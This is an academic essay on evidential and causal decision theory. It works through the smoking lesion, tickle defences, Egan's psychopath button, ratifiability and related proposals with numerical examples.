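Isaacs and Levinstein treat Jane's credences as real features of her mind, independent of her choices. Many decision theorists, whom they call constructivists, think instead that credences and utilities represent an agent's preferences. On the usual version of this view, being certain of a proposition means being willing to bet on it at any odds. So if Jane would bet at any odds that her credence in rain is 1/2, she cannot also doubt that it is 1/2.

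Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the usual version of constructivism assumes that agents maximise standard expected utility, which they dispute. Constructivists rely on representation theorems, according to which an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as having particular credences and utilities. Isaacs and Levinstein prove such a theorem for self-confident EDT by adapting one that James Joyce published in 1999. At each world, the agent ranks propositions by how likely she finds them and, separately, by how much she would like them to be true. The likelihood ranking may give some weight to decision situations she is not in, but the preference ranking must ignore them. The two rankings have to fit together only conditional on her actual decision situation. If they do, and both meet Joyce's other conditions, exactly one credence function and one suitably scaled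 utility function represent her, and she ranks options by self-confident expected utility. Isaacs and Levinstein say that similar techniques would work for self-confident CDT but omit the details.

The theorem requires the ranking by likelihood as a separate input, so it will not satisfy a constructivist who wants to derive credences from preferences alone. An agent who follows the self-confident rule does bet differently from a standard agent who is unsure of her own credences and utilities. The self-confident agent takes bets about her own credences and utilities either at any odds or not at all, while the unsure standard agent takes such bets at good odds and refuses them at bad ones. But a standard agent who knows her decision situation perfectly will bet just as the self-confident agent does, so an observer cannot tell from their bets which of them is unsure.

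Other accounts of credence raise a similar difficulty. Goldstein and Waxman, in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, define an agent's confidence in a proposition as the objective chance that she will rely on it in practical reasoning. If Jane's choices always rely on the truth about her decision situation, this definition seems to make her fully confident of that truth. Zollman and Dorst discuss an agent whose numbers for heads and tails add up to more than 1, but who always corrects them before she acts. They say that the original numbers are not really her credences, only something she uses to generate them. A critic could likewise claim that c is only something Jane uses to generate her real credences, c*.

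This objection is weaker for some machines. Isaacs and Levinstein point to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a reward that it represents explicitly as a number. The program may also represent probabilities explicitly. An engineer could read a stored probability of 0.5 from such a machine's memory and then watch the machine bet as if the probability were 1. Nobody can inspect a person's credences this way, so it is harder to say whether someone who always bets correctly on her own state of mind is following a self-confident rule or knows what she thinks.

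## Smoking when the desire to smoke is a sign of disease

Jane's credence in rain mattered because the bets were about it. A desire can also matter because it is a symptom. In the smoking lesion example, a hidden brain condition causes lung cancer and also makes people want to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Some philosophers call this Fisher's smoking gene problem, after the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Fisher was wrong about tobacco, but the example assumes the causes work as he imagined. Smokers in the example get cancer more often than other people, but giving up smoking would not prevent it.

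Suppose Clara knows all this and would enjoy a cigarette. Should she smoke?

### The example in numbers

Clara's credence that she has the lesion is 0.5. A desire to smoke is either strong or weak, and the probability of a strong one is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it. People with a strong desire smoke with probability 0.8 and people with a weak desire with probability 0.2, whether or not they have the lesion. The probability of cancer is 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it. Smoking is worth 1 to Clara, and cancer would cost her 10. (A strong desire would normally make smoking worth more than a weak one, but using 1 for both keeps the arithmetic simple.)

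Suppose first that Clara cannot tell how strong her desire is. Someone with the lesion smokes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and someone without it with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Because she thinks the lesion as likely as not, her credence that she has it is also 0.74 if she smokes and 0.26 if she abstains. Her credences in cancer follow:

c(cancer | smoke) = 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692
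c(cancer | abstain) = 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1 = 0.308

Under EDT, smoking scores 1 − 6.92 = −5.92 and abstaining scores −3.08, so she should abstain. Under CDT, her credence in cancer is 0.5 for both acts, because smoking has no effect on whether she gets cancer. Smoking scores −4 and abstaining scores −5, so she should smoke.

Most philosophers think CDT is right about this case. In *Causal decision theory*, Lewis (1981) accused the evidential theory of recommending an irrational policy of managing the news. If Clara abstains, she gives up a pleasure to receive a good sign about something she cannot change.

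### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT reply that it does not give this advice to an agent who knows her own desires. Suppose Clara notices that her desire to smoke is strong. Her credence in the lesion rises to 0.9, and her credence in cancer to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Smoking would not raise these credences further, because people with a strong desire are equally likely to smoke whether or not they have the lesion. In other words, the desire screens off the act from the lesion. Smoking now scores 1 − 8.2 = −7.2 and abstaining −8.2. If she notices instead that her desire is weak, her credence in cancer is 0.18, and the scores are −0.8 and −1.8. Either way, EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

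This reply is called the tickle defence, after a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice of boxes gives her no further evidence about whether the million is there.

AlexMennen's forum post *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?* applies the defence to a king who wants to sleep with another man's wife. Uncharismatic kings tend to do this and also tend to be overthrown, but the adultery doesn't cause the overthrow. AlexMennen argues that the king can already learn from his desire whatever he could learn by acting on it. One commenter objected that wanting to do something is not the same evidence as doing it. This objection fails for Clara only because the example stipulates that the lesion influences smoking solely through the strength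 of her desire. If the lesion also weakened her self-control, giving in would be a further bad sign even after she had noticed the desire.

Because people often feel no tickle, the philosopher Ellery Eells replaced it with a proposition describing the agent's beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. He assumed that a hidden cause can make a rational person act only by producing beliefs and desires that make the act look best to her, and that she believes this about herself. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps that follow. Let T be the true description of Clara's beliefs and desires, and L the proposition that she has the lesion.

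1. c(smoke | T, L) = c(smoke | T, not L), because the lesion influences smoking only through her beliefs and desires.
2. If she is certain of T, then c(smoke | L) = c(smoke | not L).
3. Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so c(L | smoke) = c(L | abstain).
4. Smoking is connected with cancer only through the lesion, so c(cancer | smoke) = c(cancer | abstain).

Clara can be certain of her desires without feeling them, since she might infer them from how she deliberates. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes a version of Eells's argument in which the agent calculates which act is best, begins to incline towards it, recalculates given that inclination, and repeats this until nothing changes. Eells held that her acts would then be evidence only of what she believed they caused.

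The same reasoning leads an evidentialist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Eells counted this in favour of the defence, but anyone drawn to EDT because it recommends taking only the opaque box will count it against.

### How accurate introspection has to be

Eells's second step requires certainty. Suppose Clara has only a signal, such as the pull she feels when somebody nearby lights up, and that this signal matches the real strength of her desire 90% of the time. It indicates a strong desire, so her credence that her desire is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But her act still tells her something about the remaining 0.1:

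c(strong | signal, smoke) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.973
c(strong | signal, abstain) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.692

The probability of cancer is 0.82 with a strong desire and 0.18 with a weak one. Her credence in cancer is therefore 0.973 × 0.82 + 0.027 × 0.18 = 0.803 if she smokes and 0.692 × 0.82 + 0.308 × 0.18 = 0.623 if she abstains. Smoking scores −7.03 and abstaining −6.23, so under EDT she should still abstain. If the signal is 99% accurate, smoking scores −7.18 and abstaining −7.95, so she should smoke.

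| Accuracy of a signal of strong desire | c(strong), if she smokes | c(strong), if she abstains | EDT score for smoking | EDT score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.92 | −3.08 |
| 90% | 0.973 | 0.692 | −7.03 | −6.23 |
| 99% | 0.997 | 0.961 | −7.18 | −7.95 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | −7.2 | −8.2 |

The advice changes at an accuracy of about 95.2%. So the tickle defence can work with imperfect introspection, but the accuracy it needs depends on the stakes. If smoking were worth only 0.1 to Clara, the signal would have to be 99.6% accurate, because a much weaker correlation with cancer would outweigh the pleasure. She could also combine several less accurate signals. If two independent signals, each 90% accurate, both indicated a strong desire, her credence that she had one would rise to almost 0.99, enough for her to smoke in the original example. But signals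 from the same mind are often wrong for the same reason, so she may not be able to treat them as independent.

Lewis conceded that the tickle defence shows that a fully rational agent can never face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. His main objection was that decision theory should also say what it is rational for partly rational agents like Clara to do. Such an agent might be unable to tell how strong her beliefs and desires are before she acts, or something else might influence her choice. Clara has the first problem if her signal is 90% accurate. Sobel quotes Eells himself as saying that it is desirable for a decision theory to apply to less sophisticated agents.

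Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that every normative theory is hard to follow. CDT, for example, requires credences about the causal structure of the world, which may be hard to form. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the two theories and treat whether real agents can use them as a separate question. This is a fair way to choose between EDT and CDT, but it doesn't help Clara. CDT also requires less of her than EDT does. Smoking beats abstaining by 1 in every row of the table, so she can follow CDT without knowing anything about her desire.

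### Deliberating until the correlation disappears

Clara might be able to improve on her 90% signal by thinking. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studied deliberation as a process in time, built a model that shows what could happen. Let p be Clara's current credence that she will end up smoking. While smoking scores higher than abstaining, p rises, and while it scores lower, p falls:

dp/dt is proportional to V(smoke) − V(abstain)

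If nothing else changes as Clara deliberates, smoking stays 2.84 behind and p falls to 0. But then she learns nothing about her desires from her own inclinations, and the idea of the metatickle is that she does. Skyrms therefore assumed that the two conditional credences, here c(cancer | smoke) and c(cancer | abstain), converge as p approaches 0 or 1, because the surer she is of what she will do, the less she can learn from doing it.

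The defence still fails. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between the two conditional credences is 1.536 × p × (1 − p), which gives the original 0.384 when p is 0.5. Smoking then scores 1 − 10 × gap more than abstaining, so it is ahead only when the gap is below 0.1, that is, when p is below 0.07 or above 0.93. If Clara starts undecided, p falls to 0.07 and stays there, because if it fell further, smoking would look better and p would rise again. She ends up nearly sure that she will abstain but unable to settle on it. Skyrms wrote of a similar agent in Newcomb's problem that he is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Clara becomes certain that she will smoke only if p starts above 0.93. Since CDT rules out abstaining altogether, the two theories still disagree.

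Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, answered with a different model, in which an agent who feels some urgency to act avoids getting stuck in indecision. Huttegger objects that whether someone hurries or procrastinates is not part of her preferences, so Eells's model is a new decision theory and not a defence of EDT. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead the agent to take both boxes.

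Huttegger's own solution is to reject the assumption that ties the correlation to p. Deliberation can end in indecision, and he sees no reason why acts should still be evidence of hidden states when it does. Another problem with the assumption is that being sure of an act does not explain it, so Clara has to learn about her desire to break the correlation. Suppose she is almost certain that she will abstain, but would still be four times as likely to slip with a strong desire as with a weak one. Smoking would then be as bad a sign as ever and would score −5.92, while abstaining would score about −5. If she is instead almost certain that she will smoke, but four times as likely to hold back with a weak desire as with a strong one, smoking scores about −4 and abstaining −3.08.

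Huttegger therefore lets the two conditional credences move towards each other as deliberation goes on, whatever p is, which he calls the independence dynamics. Suppose the gap of 0.384 halves with each round of thought. Smoking starts 2.84 behind, is 0.92 behind after one round, and is 0.04 ahead after two. So p falls at first, then rises to 1. Huttegger finds that in Newcomb's problem this kind of deliberation always ends with the agent taking both boxes, even if she leans towards one box at first. She no longer stays at Skyrms's point of indecision, because she keeps examining her attitudes when the two acts are tied, and any further weakening of the correlation puts two-boxing ahead. For Clara, smoking comes out ahead before the correlation vanishes, once the gap falls below 0.1, which is the same threshold that a signal of about 95.2% accuracy meets.

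Huttegger's result requires deliberation to generate information about the agent, which it may fail to do if it cycles. Her credences and utilities must also come to capture all the evidence her acts could give her about the state of the world. This second condition holds if she acts with what Huttegger calls integrity, meaning her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts as correct. It can fail if she thinks hidden factors influence her, or that the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows more about how she decides than she does. Huttegger does not think such beliefs are irrational, but he says an agent who holds them does not expect to be fully effective as an agent.

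The model assumes that the conditional credences converge and does not derive this from anything Clara observes. If each round of calculation uses her actual utilities, she can learn about her desires by watching which way she leans, but if it uses her opinion of her utilities, she will only get that opinion back. Huttegger, following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, points out that introspection need not be conscious, since a person with unconscious beliefs may also have unconscious beliefs about them. That would explain how someone could deliberate well without being able to report her desires, but it would not help an agent that does not represent its desires even unconsciously.

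### When neither act is better in every state

Smoking is better for Clara by 1 whether or not she gets cancer, so once her act stops being evidence, her choice no longer depends on how likely she thinks cancer is. In many other problems, no option is better in every case, so the credences the agent ends up with can determine what she does.

Sobel's example is a man at the cinema who would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out, and who would hate to go and find none. He believes that a message about popcorn flashes on the screen, too briefly to notice consciously, if and only if there is popcorn. He is suggestible and expects to go for popcorn only if the message has influenced him. Going would therefore be a near-certain sign that there is popcorn, so under EDT he should go. As he recalculates, he becomes surer that he will go, and so surer that there is popcorn, until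 he is nearly certain of it whatever he does. His act is then no longer evidence about whether there is popcorn, but under EDT he should still go.

Sobel thinks the moviegoer should obviously stay in his seat, since he began nearly sure that there was no message on the screen. An evidentialist could answer that he has since discovered his inclination to go, which is a sign of the message. But the inclination came from his own calculation, which would have gone the same way without a message, so he is wrong to treat it as a sign of one. In *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), Sobel allows that the tickle defence has some plausibility for ideal agents, but holds that even for them EDT and CDT would conflict in some problems where neither act is better in every state.

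Khan finds a related difficulty in Huttegger's model. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death is very good at predicting where people will be, and he has already written down one of the two cities. Surviving is worth 10 to her and dying 0, and fleeing reduces either value by 1. At the start, her credence that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.99 if she flees and 0.01 if she stays. Huttegger's model requires these two credences to become equal but does not determine what their shared value will be.

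If the two numbers meet halfway, at 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so Tereza stays. If the first number falls to meet the second at 0.01, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9, so she flees. Khan thinks meeting halfway is more plausible, since both numbers reflect Death's reliability equally. But some causal decision theorists hold that Tereza should flee with probability 0.474, and an evidentialist can reach exactly that answer through deliberation only by a very particular route. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes both boxes no matter where the two numbers meet.

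### Susan's cigarettes

All these versions of the tickle defence require the agent to find out what she wants. Isaacs and Levinstein describe an agent, Susan, who can reach the same verdict without finding out. Susan knows that she would rather smoke any cigarette than none, but she doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She believes that a hidden condition causes cancer and is linked to one of these preferences. Someone offers her a Camel, and accepting it would be evidence that she prefers Camels.

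Susan in fact prefers Camels and thinks that people who prefer Camels are the ones at risk, so under standard EDT she should refuse the Camel. But she is unsure of her credences as well as her utilities, and can't tell which preference she associates with the disease. If she associated it with preferring Marlboros, accepting the Camel would be good news. She therefore can't work out what she should do under standard EDT.

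Under self-confident EDT, which uses the conditional credence c*, the agent can deduce that she should smoke. Conditional on her actual decision situation, her preference has probability 1 or 0, so nothing she does can be evidence for or against it. This is true whichever brand she prefers and whichever preference she associates with the disease, and in every case she would rather smoke than not.

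Clara can reason in the same way without any signal. If her desire is strong, smoking scores −7.2 and abstaining −8.2, and if it is weak, the scores are −0.8 and −1.8. Smoking wins in both cases. Standard EDT does not let her draw this conclusion, because it gives the two cases different weights depending on what she does:

smoke: 0.8 × (−7.2) + 0.2 × (−0.8) = −5.92
abstain: 0.2 × (−8.2) + 0.8 × (−1.8) = −3.08

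Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Abstaining looks better overall only because it makes the happier case seem more likely.

Under ordinary EDT, Clara should not want to use the self-confident rule, because its average score is 0.5 × (−7.2) + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −4, which is less than −3.08. Good's theorem does not apply, because her acts are evidence about the state of the world. A convinced evidentialist therefore needs some other reason to prefer the self-confident rule.

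Reasoning by cases also works only if the answer is the same in every case. Suppose smoking were worth 1 to Clara if her desire was strong and −1 if it was weak. Under the self-confident rule, she should then smoke only if her desire was strong, but without introspection she could not tell whether it was. She could still do the right thing if her choice depended on the strength of her desire, but she could not work out the answer in advance.

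### A lesion that bypasses belief and desire

Susan's argument shows that smoking is no evidence about her preference. But smoking could still be evidence about the disease unless the two are linked only through something in her decision situation. Eells also assumes this in the first step of his argument. The assumption fails if the lesion influences what people do without changing their credences or utilities.

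The lesion might cause smoking by taking control of the body. Suppose that in half of those who have it, the lesion moves the hand to the cigarette whatever the person has decided. If someone decides to abstain and then finds herself smoking, she knows she has the lesion. But her decision is not evidence of the lesion, so she should apply EDT to her decisions instead of her movements. Deciding to smoke scores 1 − 5 = −4, which is better than deciding to abstain. Abstaining scores 0.25 − 5 = −4.75, because there is still a 25% chance that she will smoke after deciding not to. So she should decide to smoke.

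A lesion that affects how deliberation ends is harder to deal with. In a comment on AlexMennen's post, benelliott suggests that charismatic and uncharismatic kings might feel the same temptation, but the charismatic ones eventually find a reason to resist it, while the others find a reason to think that giving in is safe. Suppose Clara's lesion works like this, and people with her credences and utilities decide to smoke with probability 0.74 if they have the lesion and 0.26 if they don't. These are the figures from the start of the example, so smoking scores −5.92 and abstaining −3.08. This time, EDT would recommend abstaining even if Clara knew her credences and utilities perfectly.

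Under self-confident CDT, she should still smoke, because smoking has an expected utility of −4, against −5 for not smoking. Her decision situation is the same with or without the lesion, so conditioning on that situation leaves her credence in the lesion at 0.5 and does not change the lesion's correlation with smoking. Adding her decision rule to the decision situation would help if the lesion changed which rule she followed, but not if it made her misapply the rule she had.

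Eells thought a rational agent could set this possibility aside because she would believe that whatever made her rational, including her training and genes, would overwhelm any influence the lesion had on her reasoning. Another commenter on the forum post argues similarly that an ideally rational agent could not have such a trait. This may be true, but an agent that cannot inspect its decision procedure cannot easily tell whether it is ideally rational. The choice blindness experiment suggests that a convincing account of one's own reasoning is weak evidence that nothing else influenced the choice. Huttegger's reconciliation does not cover an agent who suspects such an influence, because she does not believe that she acts with integrity.

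The conditioning rule can still handle this problem if K, the truth on which it conditions, includes whether Clara has the lesion. With the lesion, smoking scores 1 − 9 = −8 and abstaining −9. Without it, smoking scores 0 and abstaining −1. Clara can again reason by cases that she should smoke, without knowing which case is hers. If she weights the two cases by her present credence of 0.5 for both acts, she gets −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining. These match the scores under CDT because Lewis's version of CDT divides the possibilities by how outcomes depend causally on the agent's acts, and weights each by her unconditional credence in it. So an evidentialist who puts enough of her hidden structure into K will choose as a causalist would in this problem. But the lesion, like her height, is not part of the standard apparatus of decision theory.

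## A button that only a psychopath would press

Smoking was better for Clara whether or not she had the lesion. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published a case in which the better act depends on a fact the agent can't be sure of. Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He thinks the world would be much better without psychopaths, and he is confident that he is not one. He is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would far rather live in a world with psychopaths than die. Pressing it would be strong evidence that he is already a psychopath, though it cannot make him one.

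Egan thought it irrational for Paul to press. Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly support Egan's view. But CDT seems to recommend pressing.

### The calculation before and after Paul watches himself

In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz assigns pressing a value of −90 for Paul if he is a psychopath and 10 if he is not. Refraining is worth 0 either way. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose Paul is certain that he will press if he is a psychopath and refrain if he is not. His credence that he is a psychopath then always equals his credence that he will press. Call this credence p, and let it start at 0.05.

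CDT: U(press) = p × (−90) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 100p
EDT: V(press) = −90

At the start, pressing scores 5 under CDT, so Paul should press. Under EDT he should refrain, because he is certain that he will die if he presses. Lewis had accused evidentialists of managing the news. Dohrn replies that Paul would be just as guilty of this if he ignored the news that pressing brings, since that news concerns what pressing will cause.

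But p = 0.05 is Paul's starting value, before he has thought about what to do. Schwarz points out that if pressing were rational and Paul knew he was rational, he would expect to press, and so could not be confident that he wasn't a psychopath. So if CDT did recommend pressing, Paul could be in Egan's situation only if he expected to act irrationally. Even if he started out confident that he wasn't a psychopath, deciding to press would make him less confident.

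| Paul's credence that he will press | Pressing scores | Refraining scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −40 | 0 |
| 1 | −90 | 0 |

The more Paul leans towards pressing, the worse pressing looks. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath, and pressing looks good again.

### Ratifiable choices

Richard Jeffrey, whose system of decision theory ranks acts by their evidential expected utility, had already met a related difficulty. According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, examples like Newcomb's problem convinced him that the act with the highest score in his system is not always the one to choose. He therefore added a maxim, which Rabinowicz (2012), in *Ratifiability and stability*, states as the advice to make decisions that one can ratify once one has made them. Jeffrey gave no precise definition, but *Back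 to ratificationism?* supplies one: an option is ratifiable if it maximises expected utility on the supposition that one chooses it. In the notation of CDT, a is ratifiable if, for every available act b,

Σₛ c(a → s | choose a) · u(a, s) ≥ Σₛ c(b → s | choose a) · u(b, s)

On both sides, we suppose that the agent has chosen a. The right-hand side measures how well the agent would do by performing b instead, so the definition treats choosing an act and performing it as separate events.

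The test works well for Clara. Smoking is better for her whichever act she supposes she has chosen, so smoking is ratifiable and abstaining is not. In the early 1980s many philosophers added ratifiability to CDT as a constraint to deal with hard cases.

For Paul the constraint rules out everything. On the supposition that he has chosen to press, pressing scores −90 and refraining 0. On the supposition that he has chosen to refrain, pressing scores 10 and refraining 0. Neither choice is ratifiable, yet he must do one or the other. (Tereza's choice between Damascus and Aleppo has the same structure.)

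Some causal decision theorists conclude that their theory should sometimes recommend indecision instead of an act. Paul's two options look equally good only when p is 0.1, so on this view he should be 90% inclined to refrain and 10% inclined to press. Schwarz describes two accounts of this indecision. It may be a distinctive mental state in which a random process below the level of conscious choice selects the act, or it may just be Paul's uncertainty about what he will do. Frank Arntzenius seems to favour the second.

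Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in other work but thinks Egan's example fails, asks how Paul could be 90% confident of one act while indifferent between the two, and suggests that he would have given up his agency. Schwarz compares Paul to a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay, which can settle on one stack and be confident of taking it without preferring it. But the donkey can become certain of its choice and stay indifferent, whereas Paul starts to prefer pressing as soon as he is more than 90% sure that he will refrain. Schwarz adds that Paul may have reduced agency, with full control over his state of indecision but only probabilistic control over his hand.

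Anyone who shares Egan's intuition will also think a 10% inclination to press is too high, because Paul himself believes it amounts to a 10% chance that he will kill himself.

### An agent that cannot tell what it has decided

The indecision result depends on p changing as Paul makes up his mind. Schwarz allows that one can perhaps imagine an agent that has no access to its own deliberation and learns what it will do only by observing its behaviour. He sets such agents aside because real agents are not like that, and ideally rational ones probably aren't either. Dohrn, by contrast, takes the agent in Egan's case to get no evidence about himself until he acts, and cites Lewis's remark that for dithery and self-deceptive people, imagining a decision reveals less than making one.

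If Paul is like this, p stays at 0.05 after he has decided to press. Pressing still scores 5, so he presses. He could have worked out beforehand that pressing was not ratifiable, because the definition uses only conditional credences. But ratifiability depends on how he would evaluate his options if he knew what he had chosen, and he will never be in that position.

Partial access may be enough. Suppose that after deciding, Paul has a feeling about which way he decided, and the feeling is right with probability r whichever way that was. If it indicates pressing, his credence that he will press rises from 0.05 to

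0.05r / (0.05r + 0.95(1 − r))

This credence exceeds 0.1 once r is above about 0.68, and Paul then prefers not to press. At r = 0.9, his credence is 0.32 and pressing scores about −22. A much less accurate signal is enough for Paul than for Clara, because he has so much to lose that doubling a small credence changes his decision.

### When Paul does not know what he wants

Isaacs and Levinstein change the case so that Paul is unsure of his own utilities. He prefers killing all psychopaths to letting them live, provided he isn't one, but he has substantial credence that his preference is the opposite. CDT uses his actual utilities, so it recommends pressing. Paul cannot work out that CDT recommends this, because he does not know what they are.

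Suppose his credence that he wants psychopaths dead is 0.05. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 conditional on wanting them dead and 0 otherwise, so his overall credence that he is one is 0.045. If he wants psychopaths dead, the outcomes have the same values as before. If he wants them to live, pressing is worth −5 when he is not a psychopath and still −90 when he is. Refraining is always worth 0.

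| What Paul actually wants | Standard CDT score for pressing | Self-confident CDT score for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths dead | 5.5 | −80 |
| Psychopaths alive | −8.8 | −5 |

The standard verdict depends on a preference that Paul cannot identify. The self-confident verdict, which uses his credences conditional on his actual decision situation, is that he should refrain in both rows. If he wants psychopaths dead, he is probably one of them, and pressing would probably kill him. If he wants them to live, he has no reason to press. He can therefore work out that he should refrain without learning what he wants.

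The argument assumes, among other things, that Paul knows his credences, which Isaacs and Levinstein stipulate for convenience. If he were unsure whether he regarded a wish for psychopaths' deaths as a sign of psychopathy, he would also have to consider the possibility that he has the wish and does not regard it as a sign. In that case he should press, so his reasoning would no longer give a single answer. Susan's argument about cigarettes did not need this assumption.

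Paul must also have been badly wrong about himself. With these utilities, standard CDT favours pressing only if his credence that he is a psychopath is below 0.1. This requires him to be more than about 89% confident that he does not want psychopaths dead, when in fact he does.

The most important assumption is that the wish is evidence of psychopathy. Egan's description links psychopathy to pressing the button, and many ordinary people might want psychopaths gone but be unwilling to kill them. If psychopaths differ only in being willing to act on the wish, conditioning on Paul's utilities doesn't change his credence that he is a psychopath, and self-confident CDT recommends pressing. It also recommends pressing if Paul knows his credences, utilities and options from the start, because it is then equivalent to standard CDT. So this solution works if Paul doesn't know he has a desire that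 is evidence of psychopathy, but not in the original example, where he knows what he wants and is still confident that he isn't a psychopath.

Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the button case has many versions and that philosophers disagree about all of them. They claim only that the self-confident rule is easier to follow in their version.

### Ahmed's argument for pressing

Ahmed denies that the case is a counterexample. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argued that if the familiar Newcomb problems do not refute CDT, Egan's cases do not either. *Push the Button* (2012) defends pressing by arguing that the verdict against pressing leads to intransitive preferences, where someone prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C.

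The argument uses two buttons. Button A is Egan's. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it is not evidence of psychopathy, and there is a small fee for pressing it, here 1 unit of utility.

1. If Paul can press B or do nothing, he should press B. With a credence of 0.05 that he is a psychopath, it scores 0.05 × (−91) + 0.95 × 9 = 4.
2. If he has to press one of the buttons, CDT recommends A, which is better by 1 whether or not he is a psychopath. Choosing A is bad news about him, as taking both boxes is bad news in Newcomb's problem, but it does not cause what it indicates.
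3. So A is better than B, and B is better than doing nothing. By transitivity, A is better than doing nothing, and Paul should press Egan's button.

In *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, Noonan accepts that taking both boxes commits one to pressing, but he finds pressing so clearly wrong that he rejects taking both boxes. An evidentialist can agree without intransitivity, since under EDT Paul prefers B to doing nothing and doing nothing to A.

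Schwarz objects that the value of pressing A changes with the other options. When Paul must press one of the buttons, he can foresee that he will press A, so he becomes confident that he is a psychopath and expects −90 from A and −91 from B. When he can press A or do nothing, he ends up undecided, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1, and the expected value of A is 0. The two comparisons therefore use different beliefs and can't be combined to reach a conclusion. Schwarz also finds the forced choice odd. Psychopaths will die whichever button Paul presses, so his choice only affects whether he pays the fee, and reluctance to pay a fee would indicate psychopathy only if psychopaths tended to follow CDT.

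This reply succeeds for an agent that updates its beliefs as it decides. But if Paul cannot tell what he has decided, his credence stays at 0.05, and A scores 5, B scores 4 and doing nothing scores 0 in every comparison. Ahmed's chain then holds, and a causalist without access to his own decisions has to press.

Isaacs and Levinstein think Ahmed has shown at most that pressing is not always irrational. They reply that CDT always prescribes pressing, so CDT is refuted if pressing is wrong in even one version of the case. But Schwarz denies that CDT always prescribes pressing. Ahmed would also deny that the intuition against pressing is reliable in any version where accepting that intuition makes preferences intransitive.

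### Deciding with credences one does not have

Dohrn's own proposal is for an agent who learns nothing about himself before he acts. It starts from an example by the philosopher Huw Price that has the same structure as Clara's. A hidden bodily state makes Coco eat chocolate and later gives him a migraine. His credence that he is in this state is 0.9 if he eats chocolate and 0.2 if he refrains. A migraine is worth −100 to him and chocolate 1, so under EDT eating scores −89 and refraining −20.

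Dohrn has Coco suppose first that he is in the hidden state and then that he is not. In either case, his state is the same whether he eats or refrains, but EDT compares the two acts as if his state differed between them. Coco therefore knows beforehand that EDT will mislead him, but not which act it will misjudge.

The remedy is to keep the EDT formula but use fictive conditional credences. For this one decision, Coco pretends that his credence in the hidden state is the same whichever act he performs, though his actual beliefs don't change. By default, the shared value is the average of his real conditional credences, which is 0.55 here. Eating then scores −54 and refraining −55, so he eats the chocolate.

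Paul's situation is different because EDT misleads him only if he is not a psychopath. If he is one, EDT correctly treats pressing as fatal and refraining as safe. With Schwarz's payoffs, Paul's conditional credences are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, and pressing scores −40, so he should refrain. The fictive rule matches most people's intuitions about both Coco and Paul, which neither standard theory does.

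Dohrn considers using Paul's unconditional credence as the shared value, but rejects this because it would make Paul press. Dohrn's own figures don't support that objection. Dohrn assigns −100 to Paul's death, 20 to the death of all psychopaths if Paul is not among them, and −10 to being a psychopath, and sets Paul's unconditional credence at 0.25. With that credence, pressing scores −12.5 and refraining scores −2.5. Pressing would be better only if the credence were below 1/6, so CDT recommends refraining in this example too.

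Conditioning on the truth about whether Paul is a psychopath would change his credence to 1 if he is one and 0 if he isn't. The fictive value matches neither the facts nor his evidence, but he can calculate it if he knows his conditional credences. For Coco, eating is better by 1 whether or not he is in the hidden state, so any shared value gives the same advice as the truth. For a Paul who knows his own utilities and starts with p at 0.05, the rules give different results, although refraining scores 0 under all of them.

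| Rule | Credence that Paul is a psychopath, used to score pressing | Score for pressing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, no access to his decision | 0.05 | 5 | press |
| CDT, full access to his decision | settles at 0.1 | 0 | stay undecided |
| Self-confident CDT, no access to his decision | 0.05 | 5 | press |
| EDT | 1 | −90 | refrain |
| Fictive credences, averaged | 0.5 | −40 | refrain |
| Conditioning on whether he is a psychopath | 1 or 0 | −90 or 10 | refrain if he is one, press if not |

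If Paul is not a psychopath, conditioning on that fact would gain him 10, which he forgoes under the fictive rule. But he could follow the conditioning rule only if something in him registered whether he was a psychopath and controlled his hand accordingly. He would then press only if he was *not* a psychopath, so he could not believe both that he followed this rule and that only a psychopath would press.

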